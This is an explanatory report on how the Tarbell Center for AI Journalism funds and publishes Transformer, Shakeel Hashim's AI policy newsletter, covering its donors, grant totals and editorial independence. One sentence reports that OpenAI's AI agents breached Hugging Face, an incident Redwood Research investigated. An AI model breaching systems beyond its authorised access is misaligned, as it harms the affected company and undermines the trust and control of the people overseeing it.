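# The Tarbell Center's funding of Transformer, Shakeel Hashim's newsletter on AI policy

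## How did a one-person newsletter become a Tarbell publication with a staff?

Transformer is an online publication about the power and politics of artificial intelligence. The journalist Shakeel Hashim edits it from London. It covers transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to radically reshape society, for the people who make decisions about that technology. Its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism (Tarbell), is a nonprofit that funds reporting on AI, mostly in other organisations' newsrooms.

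Hashim started the newsletter alone in about 2023, as a private weekly email. He opened it to the public in May 2024, while Tarbell was paying him as a journalist in residence. He later took a permanent post at Tarbell, and in September 2025 he relaunched Transformer with a staff.

### Hashim and the private briefing

Hashim started out in business and technology journalism. His Effective Altruism Forum profile lists jobs as a journalist at Finimize, a journalist and growth manager at Protocol, and news editor at The Economist. In the summer of 2022, the Centre for Effective Altruism hired him from The Economist as its head of communications.

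Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The Oxford-based Centre for Effective Altruism describes its work in the *CEA press kit* as building "a movement of people who think carefully about which problems to work on". Many of the movement's members and donors prioritize AI safety, which is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them.

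According to *Some updates in EA communications*, a forum post from that summer, Hashim was to handle communications for the movement as a whole, not mainly for the Centre. He would seek press coverage, advise the movement's spokespeople on talking to journalists, and make sure outsiders got an accurate picture of its ideas. The movement was expecting a burst of attention around the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, and several forum members had complained that the movement had no real press strategy. Hashim started in early September 2022.

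In Transformer's 2024 launch post, Hashim wrote that for the past year he had been sending a private weekly summary of AI news to "hundreds of AI professionals", some of them powerful people in government, academia and non-profits. That puts the first emails in about the spring of 2023. He also wrote that he used to advise many AI safety organisations on communications. He did not give the month he left the Centre, so it is unclear whether he started the briefing while working there or after he left. Either way, his first readers were people he could invite privately, and he had a loyal audience among them before Transformer had a public page.

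### Tarbell's beginnings

Tarbell started at almost exactly the same time as Hashim's job at the Centre. Its founder, Cillian Crosson, announced the first Tarbell Fellowship on the same forum on 2 September 2022, in *Applications for the 2023 Tarbell Fellowship now open*. Tarbell was then a project of Training for Good, a careers organisation that the nonprofit incubator Charity Entrepreneurship had helped to start the year before. The fellowship offered people with no more than five years in journalism a stipend of up to $50,000 for a year's work from March 2023, with mentoring and a two-week summit in Oxford. The call gave global poverty and existential risks (risks to the survival or long-term future of humanity) as examples of important topics, and did not single out AI.

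By the next round the focus had narrowed to emerging technologies, "especially artificial intelligence". In its call for the 2024 intake, the Tarbell Fellowship presented journalism to people worried about AI as a way to reduce the risk. It argued that few of them had chosen journalism as a career, and that journalists could lead public debate, get people to engage with particular policy proposals and safety standards, and hold the big AI companies to account. Newsroom experience was "desirable but not essential".

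Crosson chose the name in honour of Ida Tarbell, the American reporter whose investigation of Standard Oil preceded the company's break-up. Hashim explained the choice in an interview with Filan (2025), *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*. The old name, Training for Good, remained in legal use for much longer. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, gave Training for Good $575,000 for the fellowship. In May 2025 Tarbell was still collecting donations under that name through the Players Philanthropy Fund, an established charity that lent it tax-exempt status.

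The fellowship remains Tarbell's main program. Fellows train for three months and then work in a newsroom for nine, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page of October 2026. Past hosts include CBS News and TIME. Salaries range from $75,000 to $120,000, and senior fellows earn somewhat more. Tarbell also gives freelancers and staff journalists grants for individual reporting projects. In the summer of 2026, these grants ranged from $1,000 to $20,000, as Roush (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*.

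Tarbell's residencies, a smaller programme for senior writers, are the most relevant to Transformer. Tarbell pays residents to pursue long investigations, to educate themselves about AI or to "explore entrepreneurial projects", a description that easily fits a newsletter.

### The public launch

Transformer's first public edition dates from 16 May 2024. The edition is undated, but its web address includes "May 16th" and its contents fit that date. In it, Hashim reported that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike were leaving OpenAI, summarised a new Senate roadmap on AI policy, and listed the AI Seoul Summit as happening "next Tuesday 21st".

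In the launch post, Hashim described himself as a journalist in residence at the Tarbell Fellowship and said its support was why everything on Transformer was free to read. He also disclosed his past employers and his views that AI is "a very big deal" and that governments need to regulate it.

Transformer began as a digest. The first edition has dozens of items, many only a sentence long, along with a section of quotations called "The discourse" and a calendar of upcoming events. Hashim told Filan that he wanted the newsletter to be as comprehensive and as fast as possible. He thought that newsletters from big media organisations relied too heavily on those organisations' own stories, and that specialist ones covered only fundraising or only policy.

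Hashim also published his own reporting and opinion alongside the digest. He published four pieces at launch, including a study of Meta's AI lobbyists and a piece that argued that the quarrel between AI "ethics" and AI "safety" campaigners benefits big technology companies. Later that year he covered the lobbying against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. When he spoke to Filan, he singled out an article he had written with the journalist Garrison Lovely about what he considered very misleading claims by the bill's opponents.

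For more than a year, Hashim ran Transformer almost alone. Its archive from 10 July to 6 September 2024 has twelve items, half of them weekly briefings, and Hashim wrote eleven. Lynette Bye wrote the twelfth, on how far AI companies had kept their promises to the White House. She was one of eight Tarbell fellows that year, as she writes in *AI Journalist*. The archive shows no briefing between 9 August and 6 September. Whatever the reason, Hashim had no other regular writer to cover for him.

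Within about six months of the launch, Hashim was also helping to run Tarbell, the organisation that paid him to write. When he spoke to Filan, he was both a journalist in residence and Tarbell's grants director, and helped distribute its money to other reporters. Filan published the interview on 5 January 2025, but they must have recorded it before the November 2024 election, because they talk about Harris and Trump as rival candidates.

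Tarbell's account of Transformer's origin does not quite match Hashim's. The Tarbell Center's September 2025 fundraising page describes Transformer as "a publication founded within Tarbell" and dates Hashim's residency to 2024, but the private briefing goes back to about 2023. Hashim brought the briefing's format and first readers with him, and founded the public newsletter during the residency. Tarbell's description is fair if it refers only to the public newsletter.

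At first, Tarbell did not count even the public newsletter as one of its own activities. In May 2025 its donation page listed three programmes (the fellowship, the residencies and the grants), but not Transformer. Four months later Tarbell listed Transformer as a fourth. In the interview with Filan, Hashim had called it "my own AI journalism". It seems most accurate to say that Hashim created Transformer, and that Tarbell paid for its public launch and adopted it as its own publication some time before September 2025.

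### Transformer 2.0

Transformer became a Tarbell publication and gained a staff at about the same time. By September 2025, Hashim's residency had, in the Tarbell Center's words, "evolved into a permanent position at Tarbell", and his job was to grow Transformer. That month he announced "Transformer 2.0", which he described in the relaunch post as a change from "a (mostly) one-person, once-a-week newsletter" to a team of reporters and editors.

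Three people joined Hashim. Jasper Jackson became managing editor, running the publication day to day and editing staff and freelance copy. He came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom, and had earlier worked at The Guardian and the New Statesman. Celia Ford, a neuroscientist by training who had written for Vox and Wired, became the reporter in the San Francisco Bay Area. Jamie Condliffe, formerly of The New York Times and MIT Technology Review, took charge of a new section for outside opinion pieces.

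Transformer kept its weekly briefing and began to publish reported features and analysis, many of them by freelancers. In the first batch, Jonathan Stein wrote about whether chips could verify their own location, as a defence against smuggling; James Ball about AI's environmental impact; Nikita Ostrovsky about a British government institute's criticism of how researchers test AI systems for scheming; and Ford about SB 53, another Californian AI bill. Rumman Chowdhury and Mala Kumar wrote the first outside opinion piece. Subscribers would now get two emails a week, occasionally three, with the rest on the website. In 2024 the site had two kinds of article, briefings and analysis. After the relaunch it had six headings: policy, industry, "capabilities + risks", society, opinion and the briefing.

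This made Transformer a different sort of publication. A digest relies on other outlets' reporting and mostly saves readers time, while features and investigations can report new facts but need editors and cost far more per article. Hashim had done some of this work since the launch, but only in the time left after the briefing and, for part of that period, his work on Tarbell's grants programme.

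Transformer made two more hires in 2026. In February it hired Veronica Irwin as senior AI policy reporter (Roush, 2026). Irwin, who had covered cryptocurrency policy and spent most of the previous seven years freelancing, now covers Washington. On 9 April Transformer advertised for a head of audience, a senior post "at a growing startup", to oversee how its journalism reaches readers (Transformer, 2026). It hired Oliver Kemp for the role.

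By October 2026, Transformer's staff page listed six people: Hashim, Jackson, Irwin, Ford, Kemp and Condliffe. That was one more than the team Tarbell had been raising money for a year earlier, though the page does not show who works full time. Hashim, Irwin and Condliffe had all worked at Protocol, and Jackson and Kemp both came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism.

The briefing no longer depends on Hashim. Jackson, Ford and Irwin (2026) wrote the 28 August edition, *Think people hate AI now?*, without him. In 2024, the newsletter had stopped publishing at that time of year. The format has also changed. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the 30 October edition, opened with three short items of essential news, followed by an analysis of polling on whether AI would sway the midterm elections. In May 2024, readers got a long list of links and quotations.

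### Why a staff post differs from a grant

Tarbell funds many journalists, most of whom remain separate from the organization. A reporting grant pays for one project, and Tarbell's involvement ends when that project is finished. The reporter takes the work to an outside editor, who decides whether to publish it.

A residency is looser and longer, because Tarbell supports a person and lets them choose their work, but it is also temporary. Nathaniel Popper, a former New York Times technology correspondent who was a resident in the same year as Hashim, spent six months researching AI and possible journalism projects, then joined Bloomberg as an editor. If Hashim's residency had ended the same way, he could presumably have taken his newsletter elsewhere or tried to live on subscriptions.

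A permanent post has no such exit built in. Tarbell is now Transformer's publisher and parent organisation. It presents Transformer's growth to donors as one of its goals, and Hashim is on the leadership team that helps to steer Tarbell. This backing helps Transformer recruit, since a managing editor is unlikely to leave a secure job for a newsletter whose money runs out in six months. But a decision or a bad year at Tarbell could now end Transformer, which was never true when it was a private email.

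Tarbell does not appear to have published its reasons for taking Transformer in-house. On the fundraising page, it said it aimed to make Transformer "the definitive source of news and analysis about transformative AI" for decision-makers. It also argued more generally that newsrooms are short of money and that few journalists have looked closely at the evidence on AI risk. Hashim had made a similar point to Filan, saying that reporters had good reason to be sceptical of technologists' promises but should at least treat very powerful AI as a hypothetical worth exploring. These are reasons to fund an outlet like Transformer, but they do not explain why Tarbell should own one.

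Transformer may have joined Tarbell partly because Tarbell's grants were too small to hire a newsroom. In 2025 they were capped at $15,000, and grants to whole outlets were only a plan, with a $500,000 pilot intended for 2026. In October 2026 Tarbell announced that it would give at least $10 million to newsrooms, new media ventures and series by the end of 2027 (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). The first recipients were an NPR reporting team, with $250,000, and "Machine Gods", a show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, with $480,000. Recipients keep control of editorial decisions, and Tarbell does not become their publisher. An independent newsletter like Hashim's in 2024 could now apply for enough money to hire reporters without joining Tarbell.

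## Who pays for Tarbell, and how much of the money reaches Transformer?

Most of Tarbell's money comes from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Coefficient Giving's main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tarbell's second-largest funder, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gives far less. Tarbell has not published how much of the money it spends on Transformer.

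Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, has the fullest count of grants to Tarbell. Its page *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, part of a public database of AI safety grants, lists 17 grants from 11 donors, totaling $25,993,457 by late 2026.

| Donor | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | September 2023 | $999,000 (originally $575,000) |
| Coefficient Giving | November 2024 | $816,000 |
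| Coefficient Giving | August 2025 | $2,888,000 |
| Coefficient Giving | Two further grants, dates unclear | About $18.4m |
| Jaan Tallinn | 2024 | $520,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | 2025 | $783,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | 2026 | $807,000 |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | 2023 | $593,334 |
| Future of Life Institute | 2024 | $150,000 |
| Individual donors | Various | $39,193 |

The total is slightly off because it includes $28,650 that Tarbell has since given back. It also leaves out seven donors listed in the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, among them ACX Grants, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. The guide does not give amounts, but the seven would need to have given almost $3m in total to bring Coefficient's share from 89% to below 80%. Tarbell accepts no anonymous gifts over $10,000, according to its profile on the donation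 site Every.org, also titled *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, so a donor that large should be publicly known.

### Coefficient Giving's five grants

Open Philanthropy made the first grant, $575,000 for the fellowship, in September 2023, before Transformer had a public page. The grant also covered Training for Good's general costs and let one fellow stay on longer. Open Philanthropy changed the amount to $999,000 in February 2025, according to its grant record as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*.

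Open Philanthropy filed this grant under its work on "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction", rather than under journalism. That matches the fellowship's pitch to applicants at the time.

Coefficient gave another $816,000 in November 2024, six months after Transformer's public launch, and $2,888,000 in August 2025, a month before the relaunch. There is no evidence that Coefficient gave the money for Transformer in particular, though the timing of the August grant suggests a possible link to the relaunch.

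These three grants total $4.7m, leaving about $18.4m in two others whose dates and purposes are unclear. Most of that money probably arrived after September 2025, because Tarbell was then asking donors for $6.4m for the following year, which it would hardly have needed to do if it already expected $18m.

The two large grants also make Tarbell much more dependent on Coefficient, which would account for about 62% of the recorded total without them. In 2023, the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that build up the effective altruism movement, gave slightly more than Open Philanthropy's original $575,000.

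### Jaan Tallinn and the smaller donors

Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has little money of its own. The fund collects applications, and a changing group of independent assessors recommends grants. Donors such as Tallinn then pay for the grants. The donors' priorities guide the assessors but do not bind them. The fund started in 2019 with about $2m from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that Tallinn had supported. Sawyer Bernath, now Tarbell's operations director, used to run that nonprofit.

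Tallinn's three grants to Tarbell total $2.11m. They have grown every year, but the 2026 grant of $807,000 was only a little over 1% of the $63.64m that the fund expected to distribute in its main round. Moskovitz also contributed to many of that year's grants, but the fund lists only Tallinn as a funder for Tarbell.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, has given less than 1% of the recorded money but has received a good deal of attention. NBC named the institute as a part-funder of Tarbell in a disclosure about a Tarbell fellow, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. That disclosure did not concern Transformer.

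### The matched fundraiser and the returned donations

In September 2025 Tarbell tried to raise more money from the public. The Survival and Flourishing Fund promised to match donations up to $200,000, so $200,000 in donations would have brought in $400,000. The fund's records split Tallinn's 2025 grant into $583,000 and $200,000. The second amount is almost certainly the matching money, since it equals the cap. It is unclear whether Tarbell raised enough to claim all of it.

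Tarbell ran its main appeal on another site and a supplementary one on Manifund, where six people gave a total of $28,650. Most of this came from Marius Hobbhahn and Ryan Kidd, who both work on AI safety and gave $10,000 each. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and Kidd helps to run a training programme for safety researchers. Hobbhahn wrote on the Tarbell Center's fundraising page that Tarbell's journalists had often asked better questions than their senior colleagues and made fewer factual errors. He was referring to the journalists Tarbell trains and places in newsrooms, not to Transformer.

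Marcus Abramovitch, who gave $7,500, objected to Tarbell's matching campaigns and to its "trying very hard for non-OP dollars", meaning money from anyone but Open Philanthropy. He called both "a sort of tragedy of the commons". Presumably he meant that if every group in the movement chases the same few independent donors, they mostly take money from one another. That may be true for the movement as a whole, but a publisher of journalism has its own reasons for not wanting to rely on a single donor.

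On 24 September 2026 Tarbell announced that it had returned the $28,650 to Manifund and would take no more money through the site, citing Manifund's decision to hire Caroline Ellison. Ellison had run Alameda Research, the trading firm at the centre of the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and had pleaded guilty to her part in it. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors. Tarbell did not explain its objection further or mention the matching money.

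Giving the donations back cost Tarbell about 0.1% of its recorded income. It could not part with Coefficient so easily.

### How much of the money came later

Tarbell had far less money when it first backed Transformer than it has now. The large grants that clearly came before the public launch in May 2024 were from Open Philanthropy and the EA Infrastructure Fund, and were originally worth about $1.2m in total. By the relaunch in September 2025, the grants with known dates added up to about $6m, not counting Tallinn's grant for that year. Tarbell's budget for 2025 was about $4m.

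Tarbell then planned to grow to $14m a year by 2027. The $6.4m it sought for 2026 was to pay for 20 fellows a year instead of 16, twice as much in reporting grants, a larger residency programme and a five-person team at Transformer. It aimed to support 10,000 high-quality stories about AI at major outlets by 2030.

Some people who wanted Tarbell to do well doubted that it needed to grow this fast. Abramovitch worried that it had not been very cost-effective, though he said he had not done many calculations. In a November 2025 guide for donors, which Manifund reproduces, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rated Tarbell's funding needs as high. But he was unsure whether AI journalism needed more investment, since he never had trouble finding technology reporting to write about. He was mainly discussing the fellowships.

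The $10m newsroom fund of October 2026 is part of this later expansion and is twenty times the size of the pilot Tarbell had planned a year earlier. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, described Tarbell as "close to the AI safety movement". The first two awards totaled $730,000, leaving more than $9m to give out. It is unclear which donors financed the fund, or whether the planned $14m budget includes it.

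None of the money announced so far is for Transformer, and the fund may even pay for Transformer's competitors. The fund's priorities, as Roush lists them, include investigations of lobbying, reporting on the leading AI companies, and AI policy in the United States, Britain and the European Union, all of which Transformer covers.

### Transformer's share

Transformer takes no advertising and describes itself as primarily funded by Coefficient Giving. Coefficient may set money aside for Transformer, or Tarbell may pay for it out of general funds. Coefficient accounts for 89% of Tarbell's recorded income, so the description would be accurate either way.

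No known grant is earmarked for Transformer. Open Philanthropy's first grant was for the fellowship and Training for Good. Tallinn's 2024 grant was also for the fellowship, at least by name, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund recorded it as general support for the Tarbell Fellowship. His two later grants were general support for Tarbell as a whole, which Tarbell can spend on any programme it chooses. So some of Tallinn's money may well pay for Transformer, though no public record shows this.

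Tarbell's fundraising appeals do not show how much of its money reaches Transformer. On its 2025 fundraising page, the Tarbell Center gave the cost of its 2026 reporting grants ($800,000) and of the newsroom pilot, but for Transformer it gave only a subscriber target and the size of the team.

No tax return with a figure for Transformer has come to light. American charities have to file a yearly public return, Form 990, but in its early years Tarbell received donations through the Players Philanthropy Fund, whose return covers every project it hosts. Tarbell has since set up its own corporation, which received Tallinn's grants in 2025 and 2026. A return from that corporation would show Tarbell's total income and spending and the cost of its three largest programmes, which might or might not include Transformer.

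Staff numbers can't be reliably converted into a budget. Manifund counts 12 people at Tarbell in October 2026, and Transformer's page lists six, but it is unclear whether the 12 include the six. Transformer also pays freelancers, and salaries in London, Washington and San Francisco can differ widely.

### What else the donors fund and own

Tarbell's main donors want to reduce the risks from advanced AI, and they pay many other organisations to work on that. In 2026 Coefficient Giving was looking for founders to start new AI safety projects. Its appeal, *Project Tailwind*, opens with "The world is not ready for transformative AI", a subject Transformer also covers.

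Coefficient also funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. Redwood runs on a $36m grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That grant is larger than Tarbell's total recorded funding.

Tallinn has also funded several groups that try to change AI law. In 2024, the year of the first grant to Tarbell, Tallinn gave $1,621,000 to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and $50,000 to Encode Justice. Both groups sponsored SB 1047, the Californian bill whose opponents Hashim criticised that year. In 2025 Tallinn gave $1,635,000 to the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and argues for regulation.

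Moskovitz and Tallinn sometimes fund the same organisations. For its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $480,000 from Moskovitz and $1,017,000 from Tallinn for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Both also supported the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and Hobbhahn's Apollo Research. The list also includes the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the American right, which received $785,000 from Moskovitz and $254,000 from Tallinn.

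Both men have also invested in Anthropic, one of the companies Transformer covers most closely. Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. It is harder to establish what Moskovitz's stake is worth now, or whether he holds it personally or through a charity. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, wrote only that he suspected both donors were "pretty leveraged into AI". Chen co-founded Manifund and knows this group of funders well, but his suspicion doesn't establish what they own.

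The investments affect Tarbell's budget as well as its reputation. Stan reported in September 2026 that the next wave of AI safety funding, which she put at $40bn a year, depended on two stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. A commenter on a draft cited an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude and thought the true figure was higher. If Chen is right about the donors' holdings, a crash of that size would leave Tarbell's two largest donors with much less to give.

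## How independent is Transformer of its funders and its publisher?

There is no public evidence that a donor, or Tarbell's management, has chosen or altered a Transformer article. Transformer's written rules are clear about donors but much vaguer about Tarbell, which Transformer's editor helps to run. The rules also can't stop donors from getting coverage they like by paying journalists who already agree with them.

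### The written rules

Most of the safeguards are in Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, a public page dated 8 September 2025, the month of the relaunch. Someone has since edited the page without changing the date. It now uses the name Coefficient Giving, which the grantmaker adopted later that year, and gives contact details for Irwin, who joined in 2026.

Transformer's most detailed promise is that donors have no part in choosing stories and do not review articles or influence their content, conclusions or framing. If it reports on a funder, or interviews someone who works for one, it promises to disclose the relationship in the story.

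Companies can't pay for coverage or opinion pieces. When a company's representative writes an opinion piece, Transformer names the affiliation. Staff pay for their own travel to corporate events and refuse gifts worth more than about $50.

Staff may not own shares in individual companies that Transformer covers, bet on their prices or hold AI-related funds, though they may hold broad index funds. A reporter with a serious conflict, such as a spouse who works at an AI company, may not cover that company directly. They can still write about its competitors or the wider industry if the article discloses the conflict.

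The ban on shares does not apply to freelancers. They must tell their editor about any potential conflict, and the editor decides whether to tell readers.

Tarbell also has its own protections. It names donors who give more than $10,000, and its director, Cillian Crosson, describes two firewalls in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). One keeps donors out of Tarbell's work, and the other keeps Tarbell out of the news organisations it funds. Because Tarbell owns Transformer, it is unclear whether the second firewall covers it.

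Transformer's standards don't settle how independent it is of Tarbell. They name Tarbell as the publisher and state that Transformer "retains editorial independence" and that its articles represent only the views of its own reporters and contributors. This promise is much weaker than the one about donors. It does not specifically rule out Tarbell suggesting stories or reading drafts, and the standards do not explain who sets Transformer's budget or who could dismiss its editor. They direct readers with a complaint to write to Hashim.

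### What the 2024 launch post admitted

Transformer had almost no written rules when it opened to the public, but Hashim was open about the risk of bias. He wrote in the launch post that neither Open Philanthropy nor Tarbell had any editorial control over him, "but the potential for bias is there", and told readers that Open Philanthropy paid for a lot of AI safety work and advocacy.

The 2025 standards contain no such admission. They specify which shares a reporter may own and name Coefficient as the main funder, but they don't mention that Coefficient also funds AI safety groups, some of which Transformer covers. New readers therefore aren't told why Coefficient might care what Transformer's reporters write. The staff page lists Hashim's old job at the Centre for Effective Altruism but omits his work advising AI safety organisations, which the launch post had disclosed.

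Transformer also states its views more cautiously than it used to. In 2024 Hashim wrote that governments need to regulate AI. In its 2025 standards, Transformer commits only to the belief that transformative AI might be close and might pose large risks to society. It does not claim to know how likely this is, and it encourages staff and contributors to disagree. The change may simply reflect the move from one writer to a team. Hashim still argues for regulation. In Transformer's 7 August 2026 briefing, *A secret AI framework won't work*, he wrote that Congress should take control of AI governance.

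Hashim's defence is that Transformer is openly opinionated, like The Economist. He wrote in 2024 that he did not believe in hiding his opinions for the sake of "objectivity", and that he trusted readers to make up their own minds. This is a good answer to accusations of a hidden agenda, since readers who know that he wants regulation can allow for it when he praises a bill. But it's much harder for them to allow for stories that Transformer never commissions.

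### Hashim's other roles at Tarbell

Hashim, Transformer's editor, sits on Tarbell's leadership team. In its 2025 fundraising appeal on Manifund, Tarbell listed him among its senior staff, alongside Crosson and the directors of partnerships and operations, and so presented him to donors as one of the people their money would support. It is unclear whether he deals with donors himself.

Transformer could hardly keep its present staff without Coefficient's money. An editor who knows this might hesitate over a harsh story about Coefficient even without being threatened, and outsiders would not be able to see that hesitation. An outlet with thousands of paying subscribers faces less of this pressure because it can lose any one of them with little harm.

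Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, thinks journalists should not vet donors for their politics. He argues in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026) that turning some donors away casts doubt on a newsroom's coverage of them and seems to endorse the rest. By that reasoning, Transformer was right to accept Coefficient's money, but the argument does not make it any safer to depend on one donor for nearly all its funding.

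Hashim also helps decide which other journalists Tarbell pays. Creative Writing News' *The Tarbell AI Reporting Grants* names him as one of five judges for the round that closed in March 2026 and describes the panel as independent, although he works for Tarbell. The other four judges came from outside the organisation: Casey Newton of Platformer, Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI, Sharon Weinberger of The Wall Street Journal and Scott Rosenberg, formerly of Axios.

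The round's priorities included AI policy and the leading AI companies, which are also Transformer's main subjects. So Hashim could be reading competitors' pitches before they publish and voting on whether they get paid. Tarbell presumably wants him on the panel because he knows the subject. It is unclear whether he steps aside when a pitch overlaps with something Transformer is working on.

The people in this field are closely connected. Newton, who was a judge alongside Hashim in the spring, co-hosts "Machine Gods", which won a large Tarbell grant in October. His co-host, Kevin Roose, said Tarbell had not interfered in editorial decisions when it worked with Platformer.

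Transformer's disclosure rules cover only romantic and financial relationships, and its standards state that it will not disclose friendships. There is a practical case for this, since most specialist reporters become friendly with some of their sources and listing them all would be absurd. But Hashim was once the head of communications for a movement that many AI safety groups and their donors come from, so his friends may well include people whose organisations he now covers.

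### Choosing whom to fund

A donor can shape journalism without touching an article. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an attack on Tarbell's grants and fellowships, makes this argument well. Judges score the grant applications, and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree. Whoever decides which pitches get thousands of dollars and which get nothing is using editorial power before anyone has written a word. Dossier concedes that no public memo shows Tarbell giving orders to reporters, but on its theory Tarbell doesn't need to give any.

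The piece's point about selection stands, and it fits Transformer better than it fits the grants, though much of the rest of the piece is invective and treats nearly all worry about AI as "doomerism". Hashim had his views and his first readers before Transformer went public with Tarbell's support. The money gave him a staff and did not need to change his mind. Even if every firewall worked perfectly, donors who worry about AI would still have paid for more journalism by people who take that worry seriously.

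The same history is also a defence of Hashim. He is not writing what he writes because Coefficient pays him to.

Tarbell has replied that it judges fellowship applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", according to the Washington Examiner. That answers the concern about bias only if the judges don't assume that anyone who understands AI must be worried about it. Tarbell's call for 2024 applicants was aimed at people who were already worried.

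It isn't clear how Transformer chooses its own staff. Its stated views probably put off journalists who think transformative AI is a fantasy. But Jackson, Irwin and Condliffe came from ordinary newsrooms, not from AI safety groups, which is weak evidence against the idea that Tarbell hires only believers.

Newspaper owners have long picked editors they agree with, and the usual remedy is to have other papers with different owners. The AI industry also funds journalism. OpenAI has given $25 million to American newsrooms in the last few years, by Tofel's count, and is now the country's largest corporate supporter of journalism.

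OpenAI also bought a daily technology talk show, TBPN, in the spring of 2026. *AI populism's safety problem*, a Transformer briefing from early April, noted that the show's staff would report to OpenAI's Chris Lehane and help with the company's marketing, and said this raised questions about the show's claim to editorial independence. Readers could fairly ask a similar question about Transformer, whose editor sits on the leadership team of its publisher, Tarbell. The TBPN case is worse because OpenAI sells products the show covers, whereas Tarbell sells no AI.

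### The complaints about Tarbell's fellows

The best-known complaints about Tarbell concern its fellows in other newsrooms, not Transformer. In the autumn of 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that Tarbell paid the reporter and that one of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute, appeared in the story. NBC then quietly added a disclosure.

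The account comes from *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, by Semafor's media editor, Tani (2025). He says OpenAI objected to who had paid for the story, not to the reporting itself. The company declined to comment to him.

OpenAI had a point about the disclosure, which NBC should have included from the start, but the omission does not make the story wrong. Crosson told Tani it was "telling" that OpenAI had tried to discredit the reporting instead of answering its findings. He also said Tarbell never directs fellows' coverage, assignments or angles. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient's communications director and a former executive editor of TIME, said Coefficient was not involved in coverage decisions either.

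Tani thought that the fellows had produced real scoops, and that some of their work was positive about AI or critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But he suggested that editors think twice before taking in journalists paid by an outside group with a point of view on such a big story, at a time when few people trust the media. Semafor itself had hosted a Tarbell fellow, but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

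Crosson's defence of the fellows does not fully apply to Transformer. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and The Verge's parent company told Tani that fellows answer to the newsroom's editors. A fellow who wanted to favour a Tarbell donor would therefore have to get the story past an editor whom Tarbell does not employ. Transformer's articles don't have to get past such an editor.

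The Washington Examiner went further and argued that the fellowship was shaping what fellows wrote. It reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. This is weak evidence, because the Examiner gave no counts and did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who also write a great deal about safety and regulation. The subjects it found suspicious included deepfakes, cheating and the energy use of data centres, which also worry many people with no connection to effective altruism. The Examiner also offered an innocent explanation, that negative headlines attract more readers.

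A better test would have compared fellows with other AI reporters in the same newsrooms. The Examiner made a stronger point when it noted that NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing large layoffs. Outside money can keep one kind of reporting going while a newsroom cuts others, even if nobody interferes with any story.

### The New York Times columnist and the call for Huang to resign

Another dispute, in November 2026, involved Tarbell only slightly. *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, repeats an account of it from the American site ZeroHedge. The New York Times had just hired Jasmine Sun to write about AI for its opinion section. On the day Anthropic priced its shares for its stock market listing, the paper ran an article by Sun on what the company's employees believe. The article did not mention that Sun had earlier received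 $50,000 from Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that owned Anthropic shares.

Sun had also taken money from Tarbell. Crosson replied that Tarbell had paid only for a story about data centres that August, which disclosed the support, and had not paid for anything in The New York Times. There is no direct evidence that any investor influenced Sun's article.

The same report mentions Transformer because of a column about Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. On 9 November, Hashim (2026) argued in *Jensen Huang should resign* that Huang appeared to have misled employees, investors and the public about an affair. Huang resigned three days later, and Nvidia's board reappointed him on 23 November. The column has no funding note and did not need one, because Nvidia does not fund Tarbell.

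Transformer's standards also promise that it will contact anyone it criticises before publication and fairly reflect the reply where relevant. In the column, Hashim quoted earlier statements by Huang, Nvidia's spokesman and its board, but he did not mention asking any of them for a response. He may have asked and received no reply.

### A small check of three articles

Transformer's disclosure rule is easy to test in principle. The table covers the April and August briefings and the 16 October lead article, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Three articles are too few to show Transformer's usual practice.

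| Article | Relevant subjects | Funding note | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
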